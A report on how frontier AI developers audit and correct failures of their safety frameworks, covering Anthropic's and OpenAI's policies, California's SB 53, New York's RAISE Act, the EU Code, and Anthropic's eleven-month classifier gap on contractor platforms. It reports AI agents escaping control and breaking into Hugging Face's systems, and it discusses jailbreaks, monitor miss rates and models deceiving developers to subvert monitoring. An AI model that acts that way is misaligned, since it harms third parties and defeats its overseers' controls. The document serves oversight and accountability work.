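# Internal audit and corrective action in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

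## What a safety framework is, and what audit and corrective action add to it

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company says how it will handle the most severe risks from its most capable models. The company names the abilities it regards as dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the precautions it will take once a model has them. Two of the best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first issued the RSP in September 2023. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have published similar documents. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, and laws in California and the European Union now attach duties to them.

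A safety framework is largely a set of promises, which companies sometimes fail to keep. For example, a test may run late, or a monitoring tool may cover less than everyone assumed. Industries with longer experience of dangerous technology plan for such failures. They have an internal audit team that is independent of the company's managers, tests whether safety controls work, and reports to the board. They also have a procedure for corrective action, which means removing the cause of a fault so that it does not recur, then checking that the fix worked. A company can choose its danger thresholds very well without having an internal audit team or a corrective action procedure.

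### One threshold and its safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a new risk analysis. Anthropic lists four, including one for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

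Anthropic's response is a set of safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Classifiers, which are separate AI models, screen exchanges with Claude for dangerous content, though trusted users can get exemptions. The company looks for jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) by having testers attack the system, paying outsiders who find weaknesses, and gathering intelligence on real attempts. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could use to run the model without safeguards. Anthropic's online log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) still includes a more detailed plan from October 2024. Under that plan, classifiers score each answer piece by piece as the model writes it, slower monitoring checks exchanges afterwards, and Anthropic uses a rapid-response procedure to retrain the classifiers when a new jailbreak appears.

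Anthropic also says that any developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic has kept its own plans separate from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to commit to alone. An auditor could use test results to determine whether Anthropic still runs classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, but a judgment that an argument is "strong" would depend a good deal on who reads it.

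Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then apply strict security controls, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. For each plausible route to harm, staff choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and the level of efficacy it must reach. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, recommends whether the safeguards suffice. OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision. Setting the efficacy level in advance helps with audit because staff agree on what counts as failure before a safeguard fails.

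### Breaches and incidents, corrections and corrective actions

A breach is a failure to do what the framework requires, whether or not harm follows. An incident is an event that caused harm or could have, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Suppose a restaurant requires a monthly check of its fire extinguishers. If the manager does the check three days late and nothing burns, the restaurant has had a breach but no incident. A pan fire would be an incident even if the manager had done every check on time.

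In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed a lapse almost identical to the late check. It had finished its latest round of model evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ran out, and it judged that this posed minimal risk. A more serious case occurred in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was an incident regardless of what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not applied its monitoring to every run in which models used tools. Whether that gap was also a breach depends on what the framework required for those runs, not on the damage at Hugging Face.

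Corrective action differs from correction, which deals only with the immediate fault. When rain comes through a ceiling, putting a bucket under the drip and repainting the stain is a correction. Corrective action means finding and replacing the cracked roof tile, then checking the ceiling after the next storm. A careful owner would also inspect the other tiles, which engineers call an extent-of-condition review.

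In practice, it can be hard to tell corrective action from loosening a rule. Anthropic dealt with its late evaluations by clarifying the rule and lengthening the interval from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval led to rushed work. If the timetable was the cause, lengthening it removes the cause, but it also permits the same delay. Outsiders couldn't tell from later punctual evaluations whether the company had become better at tracking its deadlines, though Anthropic did conclude that it needed to improve how it tracked compliance. Its response to another lapse from the same review looks more like corrective action. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and Anthropic began to track such gaps systematically.

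### The cycle in management-system standards

Management-system standards cover how an organisation runs a process, not how well its product performs. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published one for organisations that develop or use AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It has the same basic structure as older standards for quality and information security. Clause 9 covers checking performance, and clause 10 covers improvement. In the standard, a "nonconformity" is any failure to meet a requirement, so a breach of a safety framework would count as one if the company had brought the framework into its management system.

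| Step | Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 9.1, 9.2 | Monitor and measure performance; run internal audits at planned intervals |
| Record | 10.2 | Keep documents on each nonconformity, the action taken and the result |
| Escalate | 9.2, 9.3 | Report audit results to the relevant managers; put trends in nonconformities before top management |
| Find the cause | 10.2 | Determine the cause, and whether similar faults exist or could occur |
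| Fix | 10.2 | Control and correct the fault, deal with its consequences, and remove the cause where needed |
| Verify | 10.2 | Review whether the corrective action was effective |
| Review | 9.3 | Have top management examine at planned intervals whether the whole system is still suitable, adequate and effective |

Under clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation first contains the fault and then decides whether it needs to remove a cause, with effort that should be proportionate to the effects. Escalation has no clause of its own, so the table combines two others to cover it. The independence requirements are fairly light. Auditors must be objective and impartial, which in practice means that they do not audit their own work, but their findings can go to managers and need not reach the board. The standard also sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a company could follow every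 clause while using weak risk thresholds.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks cover the early steps of this cycle better than the late ones. Under Anthropic's RSP, staff can report possible noncompliance anonymously and choose who receives the report. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, documenting the report and the findings, and updating the board every quarter. It also commits to regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy and, about once a year, an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating potential noncompliance, whether or not an employee reports it.

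Both companies promise, in identical words, "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if a report proves to be right. Neither noncompliance clause commits the company to finding the cause, looking for the same fault elsewhere or checking later that the fix worked. A company could therefore comply by fixing only the immediate fault, which ISO would call a correction rather than corrective action. Other parts of the documents fill some of the gap. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and each must discuss noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards differed from its previous description of them. OpenAI promises to review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

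### Three tests for each step

An audit can check whether a step in a safety framework is written down, whether anyone has carried it out, and whether there is evidence that it worked over time. A company can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Auditors use the term operating effectiveness for evidence that a control worked over a period, and they treat it separately from good design. Under SOC 2, a scheme many cloud-computing firms use to show customers that their security is sound, a type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, while a type 2 report covers how they operated over a period of months.

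The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026 shows that there can be evidence that a step meets one test but not another. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot conclusively call it a false alarm within 30 minutes. The step is written down, although in a blog post and not in the framework itself. There is some sign that OpenAI has carried it out, since the company puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power that it monitors. Evidence that it worked over time would be something like a log of how many alerts the system raised in six months, how many the teams answered within 30 minutes, and how often they paused the activity. The August post has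 no such figures, and could hardly have had them for a system that was only weeks old.

### Which frameworks are in force

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, including five times in 2026, and version 3.4 is the latest known edition. OpenAI's version 2 is older. The table lists the editions in force in October 2025 for the other five developers. Newer editions have probably replaced some of these, since California's law requires large developers to review their frameworks every year.

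| Developer | Framework | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 (revision announced August 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3, September 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 1.1, first published February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 |
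| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose name is confusingly similar to that of Microsoft's framework. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements, and called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it and the Preparedness Framework together describe the company's practices, and that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. An auditor would have to know which document a given promise came from.

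On 18 August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, the one above High. It seems not to have done so by 1 September, when it designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework from 7 October to 9 November, though it does list a revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released on 17 November, still follows version 2's three risk categories and its High and Critical levels. Version 2 was therefore probably still in force in mid-November.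 Because OpenAI had described the update as an expectation and not a commitment, missing it is not clearly a breach.

### What outsiders can see

Anyone can read the frameworks, and Anthropic's change log records how its commitments have changed. The companies also publish their own accounts of their models. For major releases, OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for release, along with details of the safeguards if the model exceeds a High threshold. It may redact or summarise any of this, for instance to protect intellectual property.

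Anthropic may cut material from the public version of a Risk Report for legal, commercial, safety, privacy or other reasons. Since a revision in July 2026, it has had to disclose that each cut exists, and it aims to justify each one briefly. At least 200 employees see the full text. Before the revision, all staff with regular clearance could see it, but those staff now get a version with minimal redactions.

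Most of the records that would show whether corrective action works stay within the company. Anthropic has no duty to publish noncompliance reports, its quarterly updates to the board or the results of its internal reviews. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public. The public can also learn late about changed safeguards. Risk Reports can be six months apart, and each can leave out the 30 days before its publication, so a departure from stated practice that began just after one cut-off date might not appear in a report for about seven months.

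Companies' records of known lapses are hard to compare because they depend partly on what each company discloses. Anthropic itself disclosed that it had completed evaluations late. A company that missed a deadline without disclosing it would appear to have a better record, so a long list of known lapses may reflect candour.

A few outsiders can now examine developers more closely. Anthropic must submit a Risk Report to external review if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, can also request a review at any time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that began in November 2026, in which four organisations that study or test AI models (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce)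 work within the company to examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

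## What the law requires developers to check and report

Three laws turn parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with two extra years for models already on the market (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Developers can show that they comply with the EU rules by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter covers the most severe risks.

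The two state laws share most of their wording. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Both laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

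### Internal governance and audit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", its term for a safety framework. The company must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally. Another of the ten is "internal governance practices" to ensure that the company carries out the rest. The statute doesn't define these practices, so a company could describe an internal audit team, a committee or one responsible manager. The law also requires a yearly review, but only of the document, so a company could do it without checking whether staff had followed the framework.

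The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes an earlier draft of the bill that would have required annual independent audits from 2030. Third parties would have checked whether each developer complied with its own safety protocols. The committee had chosen the late date to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audits to meet the objections of the bill's opponents.

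The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each one. New York also dropped compulsory audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act, and it may consider requiring more information from developers after a serious incident. The office could probably use that power to request evidence that a corrective action had worked. California's agencies have no comparable power under SB 53.

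The EU Code is the only one of the three that mentions internal audit. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility for severe risks into four jobs: overseeing the risk process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. Assurance means giving the "management body in its supervisory function" (roughly, the board of directors when it oversees executives) or a similar independent body good grounds to think the company's risk processes are adequate. Companies must provide internal assurance, and external assurance where appropriate.

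The Code is less firm about who should do this work. Companies are to spread the four jobs across several levels of the organisation, but internal auditors are one of those levels only "if available", according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Code also has a safe harbour, which presumes that a company has met the measure if, among other things, it assigns assurance to a suitable party, such as a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function or an equivalent. A developer with no internal audit team is therefore not automatically in breach, but it would need an equivalent or another way to show that its arrangements are good enough.

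### Checking whether the company followed its framework

Companies that sign the Code must also carry out a "framework assessment" every 12 months after they put a model on the market. They must do it sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their framework, or their adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. A serious incident or near miss can provide such grounds, even if it involved another company's similar model.

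According to Samwald and colleagues, the assessment covers whether the framework is adequate for the risks and whether the company has adhered to it. The company must identify every instance of non-adherence since the previous assessment, the reasons for each, and any measures it needs to take to stay within the framework. If it finds a risk of future non-adherence, it must make a remediation plan.

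Suppose a developer discovers that it released a model before finishing a test its framework required. Finishing the test would be a correction. The Code would also require the developer to work out why the release went ahead and, if the cause remained, plan how to prevent a repeat. This is much closer to corrective action than anything in the two state laws, neither of which requires a company to explain a breach. The Code has no separate step for verifying that the plan worked, although the next year's assessment should show whether the same failure happened again. The developer does the assessment itself, so the reliability of the findings depends largely on how independent its assessors are.

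### Incident reports

The deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities vary widely.

| Regime | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
| California and New York | The developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
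| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The law firm BCLP notes that the EU deadlines for infrastructure and cybersecurity come from the AI Act. The EU reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. New York's wording about reasonable belief prevents a company from delaying its report by prolonging its own investigation.

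The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. The two states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, and the second is loss of control of a model, but each counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This behaviour doesn't count if it occurred in a test designed to elicit it.

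Under this definition, a developer would not have to tell California that its AI agents had broken into another company's computers if nobody was hurt, the damage was limited and the agents had not deceived the developer in the way the definition specifies. The Hugging Face break-in may have been such a case. It fits better in the EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. The states' definition also leaves out framework violations that cause no incident, such as a skipped evaluation, so developers don't have to report them to either state when they happen.

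The contents of the reports differ too. California and New York ask for the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company can provide all of this without giving a cause or a remedy. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) calls for a root-cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and an account of what the company has done or plans to do in response. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

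Officials in both states also receive summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public sees neither these summaries nor the incident reports, because both laws exempt them from public-records requests. In January 2027, California is due to begin publishing anonymised, aggregated information on incidents, and New York is due to follow a year later. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help officials see patterns across companies, though the public would still see only the aggregated information.

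### Staff reports and updates to directors

California is the strictest of the three on staff reports. A large developer must have an internal process through which certain employees can anonymously report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report.

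SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, so an employee who suspects a breach can use the company's anonymous reporting channel. If an engineer reported that the company had skipped a promised test, the directors would have to receive the report within about three months. The law does not require the directors to act on the report, or the company to confirm later that a fix has worked.

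The law also bars developers from punishing these employees for taking their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also protected contractors, but the final law does not. Other employees who report violations of SB 53 have to rely on California's general whistleblower law for protection.

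The RAISE Act has no section on staff reporting and no duty to update directors. In the EU, companies that sign the Code commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include internal reporting channels that staff use, a whistleblower policy that the company explains to staff every year, and no retaliation against workers who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

### Penalties, and how a promise becomes enforceable

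A large developer that violates California's SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Its first draft had penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat offences, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. California's draft had a maximum of $10 million. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that either law counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

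The EU's potential fines are far larger. The Code has no penalties of its own, but the AI Act as adopted in 2024 allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026. Signing the Code is optional, but the Act's underlying duties still apply to providers that don't sign. Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025 and so has to show by other means that it complies.

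Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework mostly risked damage to its reputation. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and failure to comply can lead to a penalty. The law doesn't set how often developers must test their models, but if a company's framework says it will test every six months, the Attorney General can enforce that schedule. Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 carried no legal penalty, but a similar lapse today could be a violation, presumably a minor one if the delay was three days. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, relied on the same reasoning in February 2026 when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

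Both states also prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company that publicly describes a control it has let lapse therefore risks violating this rule. The rule also gives companies a practical reason to have an internal audit team, since an executive who states that a safeguard is in use needs some way of knowing whether it is.

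### Whether enforcement leads to vaguer promises

A company that writes the rules the state will enforce against it has a reason to write them loosely. A promise to test "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to test every six months, which anyone can check. California's law does little to prevent loose rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A developer can also weaken its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

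Some recent changes fit this account. Anthropic separated its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations weeks after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI's second framework followed in May. But the timing is weak evidence, because both companies could have had other reasons. OpenAI, for instance, was already using non-binding wording about updating its framework in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53 and before the company faced any penalty for breaking its promises.

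Defenders of this kind of law can reply that vagueness also has drawbacks for developers. A framework that omitted one of the ten subjects would not comply, and a company that deletes a deadline has to publish its reasons, which invites criticism. Penalties depend on severity and are small for companies of this size, so a developer shouldn't need to fear making a specific promise that it might narrowly miss. New York officials could argue that a framework full of generalities fails to describe the company's practices "in detail". Signatories of the EU Code must keep their framework at least in line with the state of the art and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy.

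This reply is more convincing for New York and the EU than for California. California's Attorney General could sue a company for leaving out one of the ten subjects, but would struggle to challenge a framework that covered them all in general terms. Even in New York, much will depend on the rules that the new office writes and on whether it has enough staff to read the frameworks closely. The office's first full-time hire was announced only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

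### Federal attempts to override the states

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws. IAPP described an executive order under which the Justice Department would sue states over these laws and states could lose federal broadband funding. The administration has also promoted a single federal law to replace the states' rules. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so state laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

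New York has nonetheless gone ahead with its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 17 November the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce it, and large developers have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53 was written to allow for federal action. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and state officials can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

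### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about both. Bonta argues that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

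Several of the allegations are about internal checking and correction. Bonta claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation from the complaint, that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times but had made only 27 of these incidents public.

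In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as calling the company's response to the break-in "extensive and transparent". Pusateri cited its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General's office.

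The complaint's title page cites two older laws and not SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, along with restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. That is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but Bonta can use the older laws without showing that a critical safety incident took place or that OpenAI broke a particular sentence of its framework. A breach of SB 53 could still matter, since California courts allow plaintiffs to base a claim of "unlawful" business practices on the violation of another statute.

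Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. In November 2026, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm from systems they don't fully understand, and it seeks a court order rather than damages. The organisations could not have sued for penalties under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can do that.

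The undisclosed incidents might not have become public even if OpenAI had fully complied with SB 53. A loss of control that injures nobody is reportable only if it meets the law's narrow test for deception or causes catastrophic harm, and the report would go to the state in confidence.

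## How developers find out that a safeguard has failed

The reporting deadlines in these laws start when a developer learns of a problem, so a developer that never notices a failed safeguard has nothing to report. Developers find out in five main ways. Automated monitoring may pick up traffic that the safeguard should have stopped, or a tester may get past the safeguard in a scheduled test. Staff who review the safety process may notice that a control is missing, and other employees may come across the fault in their ordinary work and report it. Someone outside the company may also send a tip.

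Anthropic's documents cover all five. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for internal reviews and anonymous staff reports. In its May 2025 report on the first ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic listed offline monitoring (automated checks of past conversations), a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, and threat intelligence. Outsiders can also report security vulnerabilities to Anthropic in several ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is most specific about testing, but also provides for staff reports and for reviews of safeguards that don't seem to be working. OpenAI described its monitoring of AI agents separately, in the August 2026 blog post.

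### The gap on Anthropic's human feedback platforms

For eleven months, all five channels missed a gap in the Anthropic classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Like other developers, Anthropic pays contractors to converse with its models and judge the answers, and it uses those judgments in training. The contractors reach the models through what Anthropic calls human feedback platforms. Anthropic first released a model with ASL-3 classifiers in May 2025, but the biological weapons classifiers did not run on any of the contractors' traffic until April 2026. The company disclosed this on 14 August 2026 in the second edition of its *Risk Report* (2026).

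According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had this access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the traffic, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught. If only the blocking had failed, reviewers would still have received a list of suspicious conversations. With the logging off too, they received nothing, just as they would have if nobody had been misusing the platform. Anthropic still had raw transcripts, so it could search them later.

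The gap had also existed from the start. Engineers often notice a fault because a number changes, such as a sudden drop in blocked requests, but these platforms had never had any blocked requests. Two fairly simple checks would probably have exposed the problem. Staff could have sent a known dangerous request through every route into the models to see whether the classifiers stopped it, and compared the number of exchanges on each route with the number the classifiers had scored.

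Weak vetting made the gap more serious. In October 2024, Anthropic had planned to check the trustworthiness of any partner for whom it loosened safeguards, to compensate for the weaker protection. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) listed manual vetting of users with classifier exemptions among the company's protections. The contractors were exempt in practice, but only the vendors that supplied them had screened them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic found many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer, a tester who tries to draw dangerous answers out of a model.

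### What the search of old transcripts can establish

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 review every human turn from the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The Next Web reported the following results.

| Source of the transcripts rated high risk | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | No reading reported |
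| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, but they found a handful of conversations that were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could help someone either do legitimate research or build a weapon.

This is fairly good evidence against widespread, open misuse. If hundreds of contractors had plainly asked for help with weapons, Sonnet 5 would very probably have flagged many of them, and they would have shown up among the 62.

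The search provides much less evidence about a single careful person. It could find only what Sonnet 5 classified as dangerous, and automated classifiers miss things. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, tested a different monitoring method at Anthropic. It caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would produce over a million false alarms. The search ended with 1,197 transcripts, so it probably used a much stricter threshold, and stricter thresholds usually miss more real cases. Searchers can also overlook part of the record. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins by its own models missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity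 incidents*, 2026).

The red-teaming transcripts are a particular weakness. Someone who had taken a red-teaming job to get help with a weapon would have been asking dangerous questions as part of the work, so their transcripts would have been in a group of 378, of which staff read only 30 (8%). Even if all 30 were innocent, the group could still have contained up to about 35 worrying transcripts, at the 95% confidence level. Reading more would have helped only up to a point, since a tester and a would-be attacker might type exactly the same question.

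Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains Anthropic's reasoning that meaningful help towards a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) doubts this because an attacker might be stuck on only one or two specific problems, and a single conversation could then help substantially.

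The disagreement is about what holds attackers back. A short conversation could be enough for an attacker who lacks one step, but it matters little to one who lacks broad laboratory skill. One person could also have spread a project over many short conversations, and a search that judged each transcript separately would miss it.

### Why the February report missed the gap

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, when the gap had been open for about nine months. The company intended the report to cover all its activities, including models it used only internally. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considered the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, then the safeguards on each. Much of the analysis of Opus 4.6's safeguards concerned universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the classifiers across a wide range of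 questions. The company rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

In August, Anthropic wrote that this first report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Its staff had reviewed the models and the safeguards but had left out one of the ways people accessed the models. Better tests of the classifiers would not have fixed that. The omission would have been easier to spot if staff had started the February assessment with a complete list of everyone with access and checked which safeguards applied to each group.

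Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". It raised the rating without having found any misuse, which is reasonable. A risk rating is a judgment of how likely harm was under the protections in place at the time, and those protections were weaker than the company had thought. Mowshowitz points out that the ratings seem to have no strict definitions, so the move from "very low" to "low" could reflect a small or large increase in the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

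The August report contains another change from "very low" to "low", unrelated to the classifier gap. After incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its current rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model would itself act harmfully.

Anthropic corrected the verdict, as the RSP requires when safeguards turn out to differ from the company's earlier description. But readers of the February report went about six months without knowing that its verdict was wrong, and for roughly four of those months the company had already closed the gap.

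Anthropic also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is probably the most important thing it learned. A company that can overlook a missing safeguard across 133 million exchanges has poor methods for noticing such gaps, and may have missed others. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right thing to worry about, and adds that such mistakes often continue for a long time and at a very large scale before anyone notices.

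### The API key and the outside tip

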